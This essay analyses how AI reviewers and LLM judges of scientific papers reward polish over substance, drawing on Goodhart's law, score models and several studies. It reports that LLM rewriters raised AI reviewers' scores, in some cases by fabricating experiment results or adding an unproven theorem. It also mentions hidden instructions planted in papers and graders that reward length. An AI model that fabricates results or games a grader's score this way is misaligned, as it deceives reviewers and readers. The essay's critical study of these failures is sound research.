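# When automated review rewards completeness and style over substance

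## How a review score can rise while quality does not

In peer review, researchers judge other researchers' work before a journal or conference publishes it. At a computer science conference, a few reviewers from the same field usually write down a paper's strengths and weaknesses and score it. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the reply, an area chair (a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers) writes a summary, and a programme committee decides. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language technology, asks each reviewer for four scores: soundness, excitement, reproducibility and an overall mark, each from 1 to 5 in half points. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) explains that no simple cut-off settles the decision. Committees also consider outlying scores, the reasons behind them and the number of papers competing for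 space.

In automated review, software does part of this work. That software is now almost always a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can write and assess it. An AI reviewer is an LLM-based system that reads a manuscript and writes a review, with or without a score. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades or compares existing texts, which may themselves be reviews. The practice is already common. Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that, in most of the conferences and journals they studied, 7–15% of reviews showed AI use beyond grammar correction (cited in Hatzel et al.).

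Hatzel and colleagues used both kinds of system in a fairly typical set-up. They converted 984 papers from PDF to plain text, keeping the tables but reducing each figure to its caption. They gave the text to six models, with instructions about the venue and format, and the models returned reviews with scores. An LLM judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then compared these with human reviews and marked which strengths and weaknesses listed by the human reviewers also appeared in the AI review. Qwen3.6-35B was also one of the six reviewers, which creates a risk of self-preference, the tendency of an LLM judge to favour text written by itself or by similar models. Its own reviews did not rank first, which is reassuring, but the researchers did not check the judge against human annotations and say they cannot rule out the bias.

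### What a score responds to

Take an invented manuscript about a homework app, tested on pupils in eight schools, and an invented review of it:

> The paper is well organised and a pleasure to read. The text reports a gain of 4.1 marks, but the averages in the results table, 64.8 and 61.3, differ by only 3.5. Pupils with the app also had an extra weekly lesson that the comparison pupils did not. According to the title, the result applies to all pupils, but all eight schools select by entrance exam. There is no limitations section. My overall score is 2.5 out of 5.

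The opening praise is about surface quality, which means anything an author can improve without changing what the text claims or shows. This includes fluency, length, formatting and tone. It also includes having every expected part, so the complaint about the missing limitations section is mostly about surface quality too. The rest of the review is about substance, meaning whether the claims are true, the methods are sound, the conclusions are supported and the question is worth asking.

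Some defects of substance are harder to find than others. The mismatch between 4.1 and 3.5 is a factual defect, an error that anyone can check against a fact, a calculation or a source. The extra weekly lesson is a judgment defect, which only an informed assessment reveals. Even if every number in the table were right, the trial could not separate the app's effect from the lesson's, but a reader has to know what a fair comparison looks like to see this. Generalizing from eight selective schools to "all pupils" is also a judgment defect.

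Suppose the author then asks an LLM to smooth the prose and add a limitations section with general remarks about sample size and future work. The new version reads better and has all the expected sections, so the reviewer raises the score to 3.5. But the pupils with the app still had the extra lesson, and the author hasn't corrected the 4.1.

The line between surface and substance is somewhat blurry. A limitations section that withdrew the claim about "all pupils" would count as substance, because it would change what the paper claims. Clearer writing can also reveal a method that a muddled draft had hidden, which gives a reviewer good reason to change the score. Two experiments still make the distinction usable. A researcher can reword a paper while keeping every claim and judgment, called a meaning-preserving rewrite, and check whether the score changes when it should not. Or the researcher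 can put a planted error into a sound paper and check whether the reviewer catches it. Both experiments also work on reviews, since a review can be long, courteous and neatly structured but fail to mention the extra lesson.

The conference wants substance, but what it has is a score from 1 to 5. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, and a proxy can rise when the thing it stands for has not improved.

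### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, stated the problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that when people try to use a statistical pattern as a means of control, the pattern "will tend to collapse". According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads as Goodhart's own account, central banks had targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The post calls the law a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

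The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following Keith Hoskin, who had already written in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Hatzel and colleagues apply the law to AI reviewers, arguing that once authors write for these reviewers, the scores may stop reflecting quality, even if they did at first.

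The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a related law at about the same time, and arguably earlier. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). One of his examples was a schooling scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors by their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching but lost that value once the scores became the goal.

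Applied to peer review, Goodhart's law predicts that some scores will be misleading. Campbell's law also predicts that the papers themselves will get worse, which is more worrying. Both laws are slogans, though, and Goodhart's "ceases to be a good measure" is surely too absolute. A score that becomes a target can lose a fifth of its value as a measure or all of it, depending on how the proxy and the goal diverge.

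Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a score can rise while quality does not. They imagine a regulator (here, the conference) that cannot observe its goal directly and selects by a metric instead.

In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus noise. High scores tend to reflect high noise as well as high quality, so the top-scoring papers are on average worse than their scores suggest. A conference that accepts the best-scoring tenth of its papers will accept some because their reviewers happened to be generous. Automated review scores are noisy too. When Hatzel and colleagues ran four open-weight models three times on each paper with the same instructions, at least one score differed from the others for 40.5% of papers. This kind of failure never goes away, but it is the mildest, because a conference that knows the size of the noise can adjust high scores downward, and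 more independent reviews reduce the noise.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the metric into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Under a normal page limit, longer papers may well contain more evidence, but without a limit, the longest paper may just be the most padded. This change cannot be predicted from data on ordinary papers. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, compares the difference between these two mechanisms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

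In causal Goodhart, the regulator breaks the link between the metric and the goal by acting on the metric or on something connected with it. For example, a conference notices that sound papers usually come with their code and starts requiring code from everybody, after which the presence of code no longer separates sound papers from weak ones. The same can happen with answer length when developers train a chatbot against a learned grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a grader may learn to reward length because informative answers tend to be long, and how training then produces longer answers that are no better.

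Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. Authors who want an acceptance feed their drafts to an AI reviewer and revise until the score goes up, a practice some researchers call paper laundering. In one version of adversarial Goodhart, a regulator creates an incentive and agents raise the metric in a way the regulator had not foreseen. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this with the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

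The mechanisms often occur together but need different remedies. Adding reviewers averages out randomly generous scores, but it doesn't correct a bias toward polish that all the reviewers share.

### A score with two parts

A small model shows how much damage this can do. Each paper has a substance value and a surface value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The paper's score is the sum of the two, and a conference accepts the top 10% of papers by score.

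If the conference could observe substance directly, its cut-off would be 1.28. The mean substance of papers above a cut-off is the height of the bell curve there divided by the share of papers above it. Here that is 0.1755 divided by 0.10, so the accepted papers would average about 1.75.

The conference sees only the score, which has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41 because the variances of independent quantities add. The top 10% by score therefore average 1.755 × 1.41, or 2.48 points. Substance and surface contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each supplies half of that average, and the accepted papers have a mean substance of 1.24. This is the regressional effect alone, with nobody trying to game the score.

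Suppose some authors now polish heavily and others don't, which raises the variance of surface to 4. The model still assumes a bell curve, though real heavy polishers might form a separate clump, which would change the exact figures. The variance of the score is now 5 and its standard deviation is 2.24, so the top 10% average 1.755 × 2.24, or 3.92 points. Substance accounts for only a fifth of the variance and therefore a fifth of that average, or 0.78. The mean score of the accepted papers has risen from 2.48 to 3.92, while their mean substance has fallen from 1.24 to 0.78.

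When a conference accepts a fixed share of papers, polish does harm only if some authors add more of it than others. If every author adds the same two points of polish, the ranking doesn't change and the conference accepts the same papers. With a fixed pass mark, even uniform inflation does harm. If every score rises by one point, a mark that used to admit 10% of papers admits 28%, and the mean substance of those papers is 0.85.

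Selecting more strictly still helps in this model. With surface back at variance 1, the top 1% by score have a mean substance of 1.88, higher than that of the top 10%. This result depends on surface following a bell curve, which makes extreme amounts of polish extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal. The paper calls the law weak when pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. Long tails favour the strong form. Suppose one author in a hundred finds a trick worth ten points of surface. The top 10% still do tolerably, with a mean substance of about 1.15, but the top 1% consist almost entirely of people with the trick, and their mean substance is roughly zero.

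Agreement between human reviewers gives a rough idea of how much of a real score reflects something other than substance. Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.264 between overall scores in reviews of the same paper. If each reviewer's score were substance plus an independent error, the errors would have 2.8 times the variance of substance, and the top 10% of papers by one reviewer's score would have a mean substance 0.90 standard deviations above average. Some of that error comes from differences in reviewers' taste, expertise and patience rather than from the paper's surface. But the estimate could also understate the influence of polish, because reviewers who are all swayed by the same polish agree with one another, and this calculation treats agreement as evidence of substance. Decisions by whole committees are noisy too. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees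 consider the same papers, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, add one ingredient to the same kind of model: sometimes reviewers actually check. They write the score as T + (1 − q)Δ, where T is the paper's true value, Δ is the error of an unchecked judgment and q measures how much verification takes place. The correlation between score and truth is then

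ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r),

where r is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true value. With no checking at all (q = 0), r = 1 gives a correlation of 0.71 and r = 4 gives 0.45, and multiplying these by 1.755 returns the 1.24 and 0.78 from before. With q at one half, even the heavily polished pile is back at 0.71.

The paper's wording suggests that reviewers fully check some submissions, chosen at random, and don't check the others at all, but the formula fits a process in which every score gives some weight to checked evidence. If reviewers fully checked a random half of the submissions and r = 4, the correlation would be 0.58. Verification would still help, but less than the formula predicts.

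### Where the hours go

So far the papers have been fixed and only their scores have changed. But authors also decide how to spend their time, so Campbell's warning about the work itself applies too. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in their 1991 multitask model, in which a worker has several tasks and is paid according to measures that capture some tasks better than others. A stronger reward for the well-measured task pulls effort away from the rest, so an employer can sometimes do better with weak incentives than with strong ones.

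Suppose the homework paper's author has ten hours before the deadline. An hour on surface adds 0.3 to the score, because there are sentences to smooth and sections to fill in. An hour on substance adds 0.1, because reworking the comparison is slow and the reviewer may not notice. Ten hours on surface add 3.0 points, compared with 2.0 for an even split and 1.0 for ten hours on substance, so an author who wants the highest score spends all ten hours on surface.

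If every author reasons this way, all scores rise by 3.0 and the ranking does not change, but each paper is a full point of substance worse than it could have been. A researcher who checked only whether better papers still scored higher would miss this loss. You et al. reach the same conclusion about prestigious venues, where scores may track truth well even though authors have lost their reason to pursue it.

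In their version, the author divides one unit of effort, putting a share e into truth and the rest into looking good, and receives a reward of f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e). Here f is the return on real work, which flattens as the work accumulates, and γ is the return on polish, which is scaled by 1 − q, the extent to which reviewers do not check. The author keeps adding real work until a little more of it would return no more than polish. If even the first bit of real work returns no more than polish, the author does none. With the figures above, an hour of polish returns (1 − q) × 0.3, which falls below 0.1 only when q is greater than two thirds. Tools that tripled the return on polish would raise that threshold to eight ninths.

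You et al. call collapse "the default structural destiny of the peer review system". The algebra doesn't support so strong a claim. It assumes that checking capacity stays fixed while claims multiply, and that authors care only about the score, although many researchers would be mortified to publish a trial that gave one arm an extra lesson. It also assumes that the last hour spent on surface adds as much as the first. Suppose instead that the first hour adds 0.30 and each later hour adds 0.03 less. The eighth would add 0.09, less than an hour on substance, so the author would spend seven hours on surface and three on substance, which is still a poor division of labour but not collapse.

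### When polish is a fair signal

A reader in a hurry can learn something about a paper's substance from its polish, although both models treat the two as unrelated. Someone careful enough to check every reference and label every axis has probably also checked the analysis. Length can be informative too. In the data of Hatzel and colleagues, rejected papers were on average much shorter than accepted ones, perhaps because accepted papers tend to be more comprehensive.

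If substance and surface in the additive model have a correlation of 0.5, each still with variance 1, the top 10% of papers by score have a mean substance of 1.52, compared with 1.24 when the two are independent. An editor who picks the top 10% by surface alone still gets a mean substance of 0.88. A quick look is therefore fairly informative, which helps explain why experienced reviewers trust their first impressions.

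Polish works as a signal because it takes effort, and careful people are more willing to make that effort. You et al. point out that LLMs make it easier to produce text that looks like a paper. When a careless author can get clean prose, a full set of sections and a tidy related-work survey in a few minutes, these features are little evidence of care, and the correlation falls from 0.5 towards zero.

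The effect on scores then depends on who uses the tools. If some authors use them heavily and others hardly at all, the variance of surface grows and the conference moves towards the bad case, 0.78. If everybody uses them and ends up at the same standard, the variance shrinks. Reviewers who read for substance would then do better than before, with a yield close to the full 1.75, and an author with good results and shaky English would no longer lose marks for the English. Authors could also spend the time saved on trial design, provided that polish has a ceiling beyond which more hours bring no benefit. An editor who sorts by surface alone gains nothing from this, because with the correlation at zero, the top 10% by surface have a mean substance of zero, the same as a random draw.

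## Rewriting a paper to please an AI reviewer

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested a fully automatic form of paper laundering, in which an LLM does all the rewriting and adds no new science. They used 60 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. An AI reviewer reviewed each paper and scored it from 1 to 10. A rewriting model then received the paper's source file and the review, with instructions to answer the criticisms and raise the score. The model could not run experiments. It rewrote the whole paper in one pass, keeping every figure and table and staying within about 5% of the original length. The AI reviewer then scored the new version. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

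The experiment combined four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5). Across the 24 combinations, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, with statistically significant increases in nearly all of them. The GPT reviewers tended to raise scores more than Claude did, which is consistent with self-preference, since GPT models did all the rewriting. But Claude's scores also rose more often than they fell, so self-preference can't be the whole explanation.

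On the reviewers' scale, 4 means just below the acceptance threshold and 6 means just above it. A rise of 0.45 is less than a quarter of that gap, so it would mostly help papers that were already borderline. Some authors have instead put hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. That is a different problem because most conferences forbid it, while many let authors use an LLM to improve their writing.

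### What the rewriting changed

Baumann and colleagues compared the words in the old and new versions. On average, a rewrite added 52.4 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29.4. It also added 33.5 emphasis words, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23.0. They report these as increases of 78% and 45%, but the percentages show how far additions exceeded removals, not how much the total number of such words grew. The net change is small, at about 23 more hedging words and 10 more emphasis words per paper.

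The researchers also read five of the papers that had gained at least one point. Most changes were stylistic. Abstracts became more confident, lists of contributions grew longer, and conclusions made the results sound more relevant. Worse, one paper gained a section of accuracy figures for experiments that nobody had run, and another gained a theorem without a proof. A paper on undetectable deepfakes gained a section on societal impact, which the researchers concede was a reasonable idea.

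These additions complicate the paper's claim that AI reviewers are easy to game "through stylistic changes rather than scientific results", because an invented result changes a paper's substance. Five papers chosen for their large gains cannot show how common such inventions were among the 60, or how much of the 0.45 points came from them. Rewarding fabricated experiments is a different fault from rewarding confident abstracts, and arguably a more dangerous one.

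The rewritten papers also became more alike. The researchers turned each abstract and introduction into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content and wording get similar numbers. The average similarity between papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529. The researchers report comparing 6,903 pairs, which looks wrong because 60 papers make only 1,770. The increase is still believable, since two related models did all the rewriting under similar instructions and would likely make the papers' style more similar. Comparing abstracts and introductions can't settle whether the papers' ideas would also converge, as the researchers fear.

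### Ten rounds of smaller edits

Hatzel and colleagues object that these instructions did not restrict the rewriting model to cosmetic changes and may even have encouraged deeper ones. They ran a more controlled test on the 984 ACL Rolling Review papers described earlier. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper, chose one type of edit from a fixed list and proposed a change in response to the review. A second call to the same model checked that the edit was of a permitted type and that the passage it replaced appeared in the paper. If the check failed, the paper stayed unchanged for that round. The cycle ran ten times.

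The list of edits has 18 types, adapted from a taxonomy of changes to Wikipedia articles. Some are ordinary editing, such as correcting grammar, clarifying an existing point or moving material without changing its meaning. Others are rhetorical, such as presenting a weakness as a deliberate choice. The most extreme are fraudulent and involve making up experiments, improving numbers or fabricating literature. The researchers ran three versions of the procedure. One forbade changes of substance. Another used Baumann's instructions without the parts that could lead to such changes, but did not forbid them. The third allowed fabrication. As a control, Qwen3.6-35B also scored the unedited papers ten times.

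| Editing over ten rounds | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, same paper scored again | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Based on Baumann's instructions | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Fabrication allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 42% | 22% |

According to the study's abstract, gaming raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% also rose in the control, where nobody had edited anything. Cosmetic editing therefore added about nine percentage points to the share that rose and took about six from the share that fell. The average change was small, at 0.20 standard deviations, but with 984 papers it is very unlikely to be chance. Noise doesn't explain the 0.45 points in the ICLR experiment either, because it should lower the scores of randomly chosen papers as often as it raises them.

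Rejected papers gained more from cosmetic editing than accepted ones. Scores rose for 42% of rejected papers and fell for 19%, compared with 33% and 24% of accepted papers. The rejected papers may have had more to clarify. Still, if weaker papers gain more from the same editing, it becomes harder to tell the two groups apart by their scores.

Allowing the editing model to cheat did not help much. It almost always chose to describe additional experiments and hardly ever chose more aggressive options, such as improving the numbers. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training held it back, or that the reviewer noticed the additions contradicted the rest of the paper, which would be to the reviewer's credit.

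The version based on Baumann's instructions had almost no effect (0.07 standard deviations, short of the study's strict threshold for significance). It discouraged content changes, but that probably doesn't explain why it fell short of the earlier gains, because the cosmetic-only version was stricter still and did best. The experiments also differed in how the rewriting was done: the GPT models rewrote whole papers at once, while Qwen made at most ten separate edits. Scoring in half-point steps on a five-point scale can also hide small improvements. Qwen3.6-35B served as author, checker and reviewer, so the result may not carry over to other reviewers. I trust the shared finding, that automated rewriting can move scores slightly, more than any explanation of the difference in size.

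### Cautious and confident wording

The extra hedges in the laundered papers look odd given an experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *When AI reviews science*. They took 100 ICLR 2025 papers, 25 from each decision category (oral, spotlight, poster and reject), and wrote cautious, neutral and bold versions of each paper's key claims. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 scored all the versions from 0 to 10.

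Cautious wording lowered the score by 0.52 points with Gemini 2.5 and by 0.26 with GPT 5.1. Neutral wording made no significant difference, which suggests that rewording alone does not lower the score. Bold wording lowered it by 0.10 with Gemini 2.5 and by 0.24 with GPT 5.1. Wang and colleagues describe the bold versions as nearly identical in score to the originals, but that is roughly true only of Gemini 2.5. GPT 5.1 lowered scores by practically the same amount for bold wording as for cautious wording, so it seems to score papers lower when the tone shifts in either direction.

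Laundering added hedges and scores rose, while here hedges made scores fall. Both results can be true, because the laundered papers also gained new explanations, answers to the reviewer's complaints and sometimes invented results. The word counts therefore don't isolate the effect of the hedges, which may have held scores back while the other changes raised them. Placement probably matters too. A reviewer who has complained about an overclaim may welcome a "may" in that sentence, but hedging all the main findings makes a paper sound uncertain. Removing the hedges from the laundered papers and scoring them again would help to settle this.

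The penalty for caution may also be partly a response to substance. "The method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy", so the cautious version does not strictly preserve the meaning. A reviewer could fairly prefer the stronger claim when the evidence supports it, but the cautious version should do better when the evidence is thin. Wang and colleagues found the penalty just as pronounced for the best papers as for the rejected ones, which suggests that the reviewers were not matching the wording to the evidence.

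### High scores before any rewriting

AI reviewers give higher scores than humans do, even to papers that no one has rewritten for them. In Baumann and colleagues' sample, the human average was 4.3, while GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 6.1, although the models' instructions demanded very high standards. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a similar pattern for ICLR 2023, where the LLM gave an 8 to 95 of the 168 papers with an average human score of 6. The inflation was smaller for papers that people had rated 7 or above.

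Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, tested nine open-weight models on the full text of papers from OpenReview, a site that publishes conference reviews. The models' average scores ranged from 7.56 to 8.98 out of 10. The paper reports that the models overrated papers by 3–5 points. This doesn't quite fit its mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's score and the human one) of 2.1 to 3.4 points, because an average overestimate cannot be larger than that error. However, the gap was 4.5–6.2 points for papers that human reviewers rated 3 or lower.

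Inflation is easy to correct if it is uniform. Poor discrimination, where the scores fail to separate good papers from weak ones, is a worse fault. Suppose human reviewers give three papers a 3, a 5 and a 7. An inflated reviewer gives them 6, 8 and 10, and a flat reviewer gives each of them 8. Both are off by 3 points on average. Subtracting 3 from every score makes the inflated reviewer match the human scores exactly. It also cuts the flat reviewer's average error to 1.33, but that reviewer still gives every paper the same score and so is useless for choosing between them.

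Something similar happened when Akella and colleagues gave two models explicit guidance on scoring and more room to reason. The average error of gpt-oss-120b fell from 1.88 to 1.13 points, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B from 2.78 to 1.85, but the researchers report that agreement with human judgment did not improve. The nine models' errors on strong papers were about one point or less, which means little because a flat reviewer who always answers 8 will also be nearly right about papers that deserve a 7 or a 9.

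A low average error can be equally uninformative. A program that gave all the ACL Rolling Review papers a score of 2.5 would have had an average error of 0.68 points. The best combination of model and instructions that Hatzel and colleagues tried had an average error of 0.65.

Inflated scores and weak agreement with human reviewers do not always go together. In the sample of 60 ICLR papers, GPT-5.1 inflated scores more than Claude did, but its scores had a correlation of 0.26 with individual human scores, compared with 0.12 for Claude. The scores of two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.14, so in this sample GPT-5.1 agreed with a typical reviewer slightly better than another person did, even though it scored papers three points too high. The sample is small, and Baumann and colleagues warn against reading much into it.

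AI review scores can also be judged against citations, not only against human scores. Akella and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b's scores correlated at 0.21 with citations over five years, compared with 0.14 for human scores. The model's scores may reflect something human reviewers miss. But the model could also have learned from later text which papers became well known, and papers are cited for fashionable topics as well as for good work.

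### Which scores predict acceptance

A larger comparison uses the reviews that ICLR 2026 received. Pangram's detector had labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues tested how well the average score from each kind of review predicted whether a paper was accepted. They used AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. AUC measures how well scores separate accepted papers from rejected ones, and uniform inflation doesn't affect it, since adding three points to every score leaves it unchanged.

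For the 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, human scores reached 0.822 and AI scores 0.710. Part of this gap arises because human or human-assisted reviews outnumbered AI ones by almost four to one, which made their averages less noisy. For the 1,850 papers with at least two of each, the figures were 0.798 and 0.751, so the gap shrank by more than half. Averaging also helps less when AI reviewers share the same errors.

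Even this comparison does not measure which scores were right. The area chairs read the reviews before deciding, so the scores helped produce the outcome they are supposed to predict. A chair who distrusted an obviously machine-written review would lower the AUC of AI scores, whatever their quality. All reviews together reached an AUC of 0.884 on the same 8,015 papers, higher than the human reviews alone. This may be because the AI reviews added information about quality, or only because the chairs took them into account.

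*Prestige over merit* (2025) cites a separate analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, in which the ratings from fully AI-generated reviews fell in a narrow range and failed to distinguish good papers from weak ones. This is consistent with the lower AUC, and it looks more like a reviewer who gives every paper a similar score than one who only scores papers too high.

The text of AI reviews can be repetitive too. Baumann and colleagues compared embeddings of reviews of different papers and found an average similarity of 0.470 for human reviews, 0.553 for Claude's and 0.646 for GPT-5.1's. Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers contained the phrase "how does the method handle", and a question that general does little to distinguish one paper from another. AI reviews of the same paper were also more alike than human ones (0.882 against 0.811), so a second AI review adds less than a second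 human review does.

The similarity scores differed much less in the real ICLR reviews (0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest), and the difference narrowed further among reviews of similar length. People who use an LLM to review presumably choose different models and write different instructions, while the experiment used one fixed set of instructions. A conference that ran a single official AI reviewer would be closer to the experiment. Embeddings capture wording and subject matter, not opinions, so two reviews can score as similar and still disagree about the paper.

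### Does rewriting improve the paper?

If a rewritten paper is clearer, perhaps it deserves its higher score. Baumann and colleagues accept that an LLM can make a manuscript more readable, but they object that laundering has no human oversight, adds no experiments and targets the AI reviewer's preferences. They also say that authors are responsible for anything the model invents, and that papers would become more alike even if each were easier to read. These are good reasons to worry about the practice, but they don't show that the extra 0.45 points were undeserved, since a muddled paper can improve without new experiments.

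Some evidence favours the objection. *APRES* (2026) presents a rewriting system that can change how a paper describes its method but cannot rerun anything, and some human participants preferred its revised papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) looked at whether revisions had dealt with an AI reviewer's complaints. Across 22 LLM-written papers, 117 complaints from the reviews of the originals were absent from the reviews of the revisions. Two of the study's authors compared the relevant passages and agreed that 81 of the 117 issues (69%) had improved.

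So when an AI reviewer drops a complaint, the paper has often really improved. But the other 36 complaints also disappeared, without an improvement that both judges could see. The reviewer may have responded to better phrasing, or it may have happened to raise different points the second time. The judges checked only the issues that the AI had raised, so an unfair comparison that it had overlooked in the original would not count as unresolved.

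*AppliedScientist* (2026) reports a bigger gain from repeated revision guided by an AI reviewer. The original papers averaged 5.37, and the best revisions of each averaged 6.53. Picking the best of several versions inflates the result somewhat, because it favors scores that are high by chance. If the noise in each score had a standard deviation of half a point, the best of five equally good versions would score about 0.6 points above their average. But luck doesn't explain the whole gain, since scores rose steadily from round to round and revision with the reviewer's feedback beat revision without it.

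A second system, Stanford Reviewer, gave different absolute scores but showed the same upward trend, which *AppliedScientist* takes as evidence of genuine gains in quality. The shared trend makes it less likely that the revisions exploited a quirk of one reviewer, but two AI reviewers can both reward polish. GPT-5.1 and Claude had a correlation of 0.49 with each other on the ICLR papers, far higher than either had with people, and both gave higher scores to laundered papers that included some invented content.

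These studies lack a comparison by experts who read the original and rewritten versions without knowing which is which, and who judge clarity separately from soundness. If the experts found the new versions clearer and equally sound, much of the rise in scores would be deserved. If they saw no difference, or found the new versions less sound, the AI reviewers would have rewarded changes that didn't improve the papers. Hatzel and colleagues call human review of the edited papers the best experiment, though they consider it virtually impossible to run after the fact. When Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review their own manuscript, it reasonably listed the absence of a blinded human evaluation as a weakness, and gave the paper 8 out of 10.

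## Grading the reviews: length and wording change the marks

Anyone who wants to reward good reviewers, or to find out whether an AI reviewer is any good, has to grade the reviews. Of 30 research funders surveyed in 2011, more than 60% routinely rated every review, as Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) note in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. LLM judges can now do this far more cheaply. But both people and LLM judges give a review different marks when only its form changes.

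### Padding a review

Goldberg and colleagues tested human graders at NeurIPS 2022. They chose ten papers, picked one review of each at random, and wrote a longer version by hand, taking care to add nothing useful. They opened sections with a sentence that repeated the heading, copied the summary into other boxes, spelled out the multiple-choice answers, and pasted in material from the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. One original review had three short complaints, and the longer version introduced the last as "the third and final con that I will point out".

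The graders were 334 reviewers and 124 meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewing of many papers) from elsewhere in the conference. Each received the paper with either the short or the long review, chosen at random, and nobody told them the experiment was about length. On a scale from 1 to 7, the short reviews averaged 3.73 and the long ones 4.29.

The study also reports τ, the AUC from the previous section applied to grades for the long and short versions of the same review. τ was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69), and a value of 0.5 would mean that length had no effect. If the grades follow bell curves of equal width, this is a shift of about half a standard deviation, which is large for an addition of 487 words of filler.

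Graders also rated four qualities on 5-point scales. Coverage rose by 0.83 points, while understanding, substantiation and constructiveness rose by 0.25 to 0.37. Coverage may have risen so much because the grading form asked whether the review commented on soundness, presentation and contribution, and the padding turned the reviewer's tick-box ratings into sentences. Those ratings were already on the review form, so the sentences added no information, but a grader looking for a comment on presentation would now find one. The rise in understanding is harder to justify, since a reviewer can copy an abstract without understanding the paper.

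Ten reviews is a small sample. The confidence interval comes from resampling the graders, not the reviews, so it shows how firmly the result holds for these ten more than for reviews in general. The graders were volunteers whose marks had no consequences, and they had not reviewed the papers themselves. They might read more carefully if a prize depended on their marks, but reviewers would then also have a reason to pad their reviews. A statistical correction for length, which some chatbot rankings use, would reduce that incentive but could penalize reviewers who write more because they have more to say.

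The experiment was part of a larger study in which 7,740 people gave 24,638 grades to 9,870 reviews. The study found that authors' bias towards favourable reviews was larger than the length bias. Goldberg and colleagues compared pairs of reviews that the same author had graded for the same paper, one recommending acceptance and one rejection. They kept only pairs of similar length that other graders had rated within a point of each other. Authors gave the favourable review 1.41 points more on average. AI reviewers tend to give generous scores, so authors' grades of AI reviews of their own papers may partly measure how favourable the reviews are.

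Graders also disagreed with each other. When two people graded the same two reviews, they ranked them in opposite orders 28–32% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers fitted a model in which each grade is the sum of the review's quality, the grader's general leniency and an error specific to that grade. When reviewers did the grading, the variances of leniency and error were 0.43 and 1.47 times that of quality. Quality therefore explains 1/(1 + 0.43 + 1.47), or about 34%, of the variation in individual reviewers' grades. The same calculation for paper scores at NeurIPS 2014 gives 45%. The 34% may overstate the role of quality, because it would include any preference for length that the graders share.

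Human grades still partly reflect a review's substance. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which journal editors graded reviews of an invented manuscript with known flaws. The editors gave somewhat higher grades to reviewers who had reported more of the flaws.

### The same review in new words

LLM judges make it practical to test the effect of wording on a much larger scale. Rewording a review for such a test is close to the AI help with language that many venues allow. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the policies of 111 venues in May 2026. Of 63 conferences on AI and language technology, 32 let reviewers use AI in limited ways, mostly for help with language. Medical journals were stricter, and 28 of 48 prohibited AI use. If reviewers may use an LLM to tidy their prose, a grader should give the tidied review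 the same mark for content as the original.

*PeerPrism* (Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh et al., 2026) provides reviews suitable for testing whether wording changes the marks. Six LLMs each rewrote 674 human reviews, producing 4,044 rewrites. The original reviews covered 160 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2024, half of which were accepted. The models saw the reviews but not the papers, and were told to change the style without adding information.

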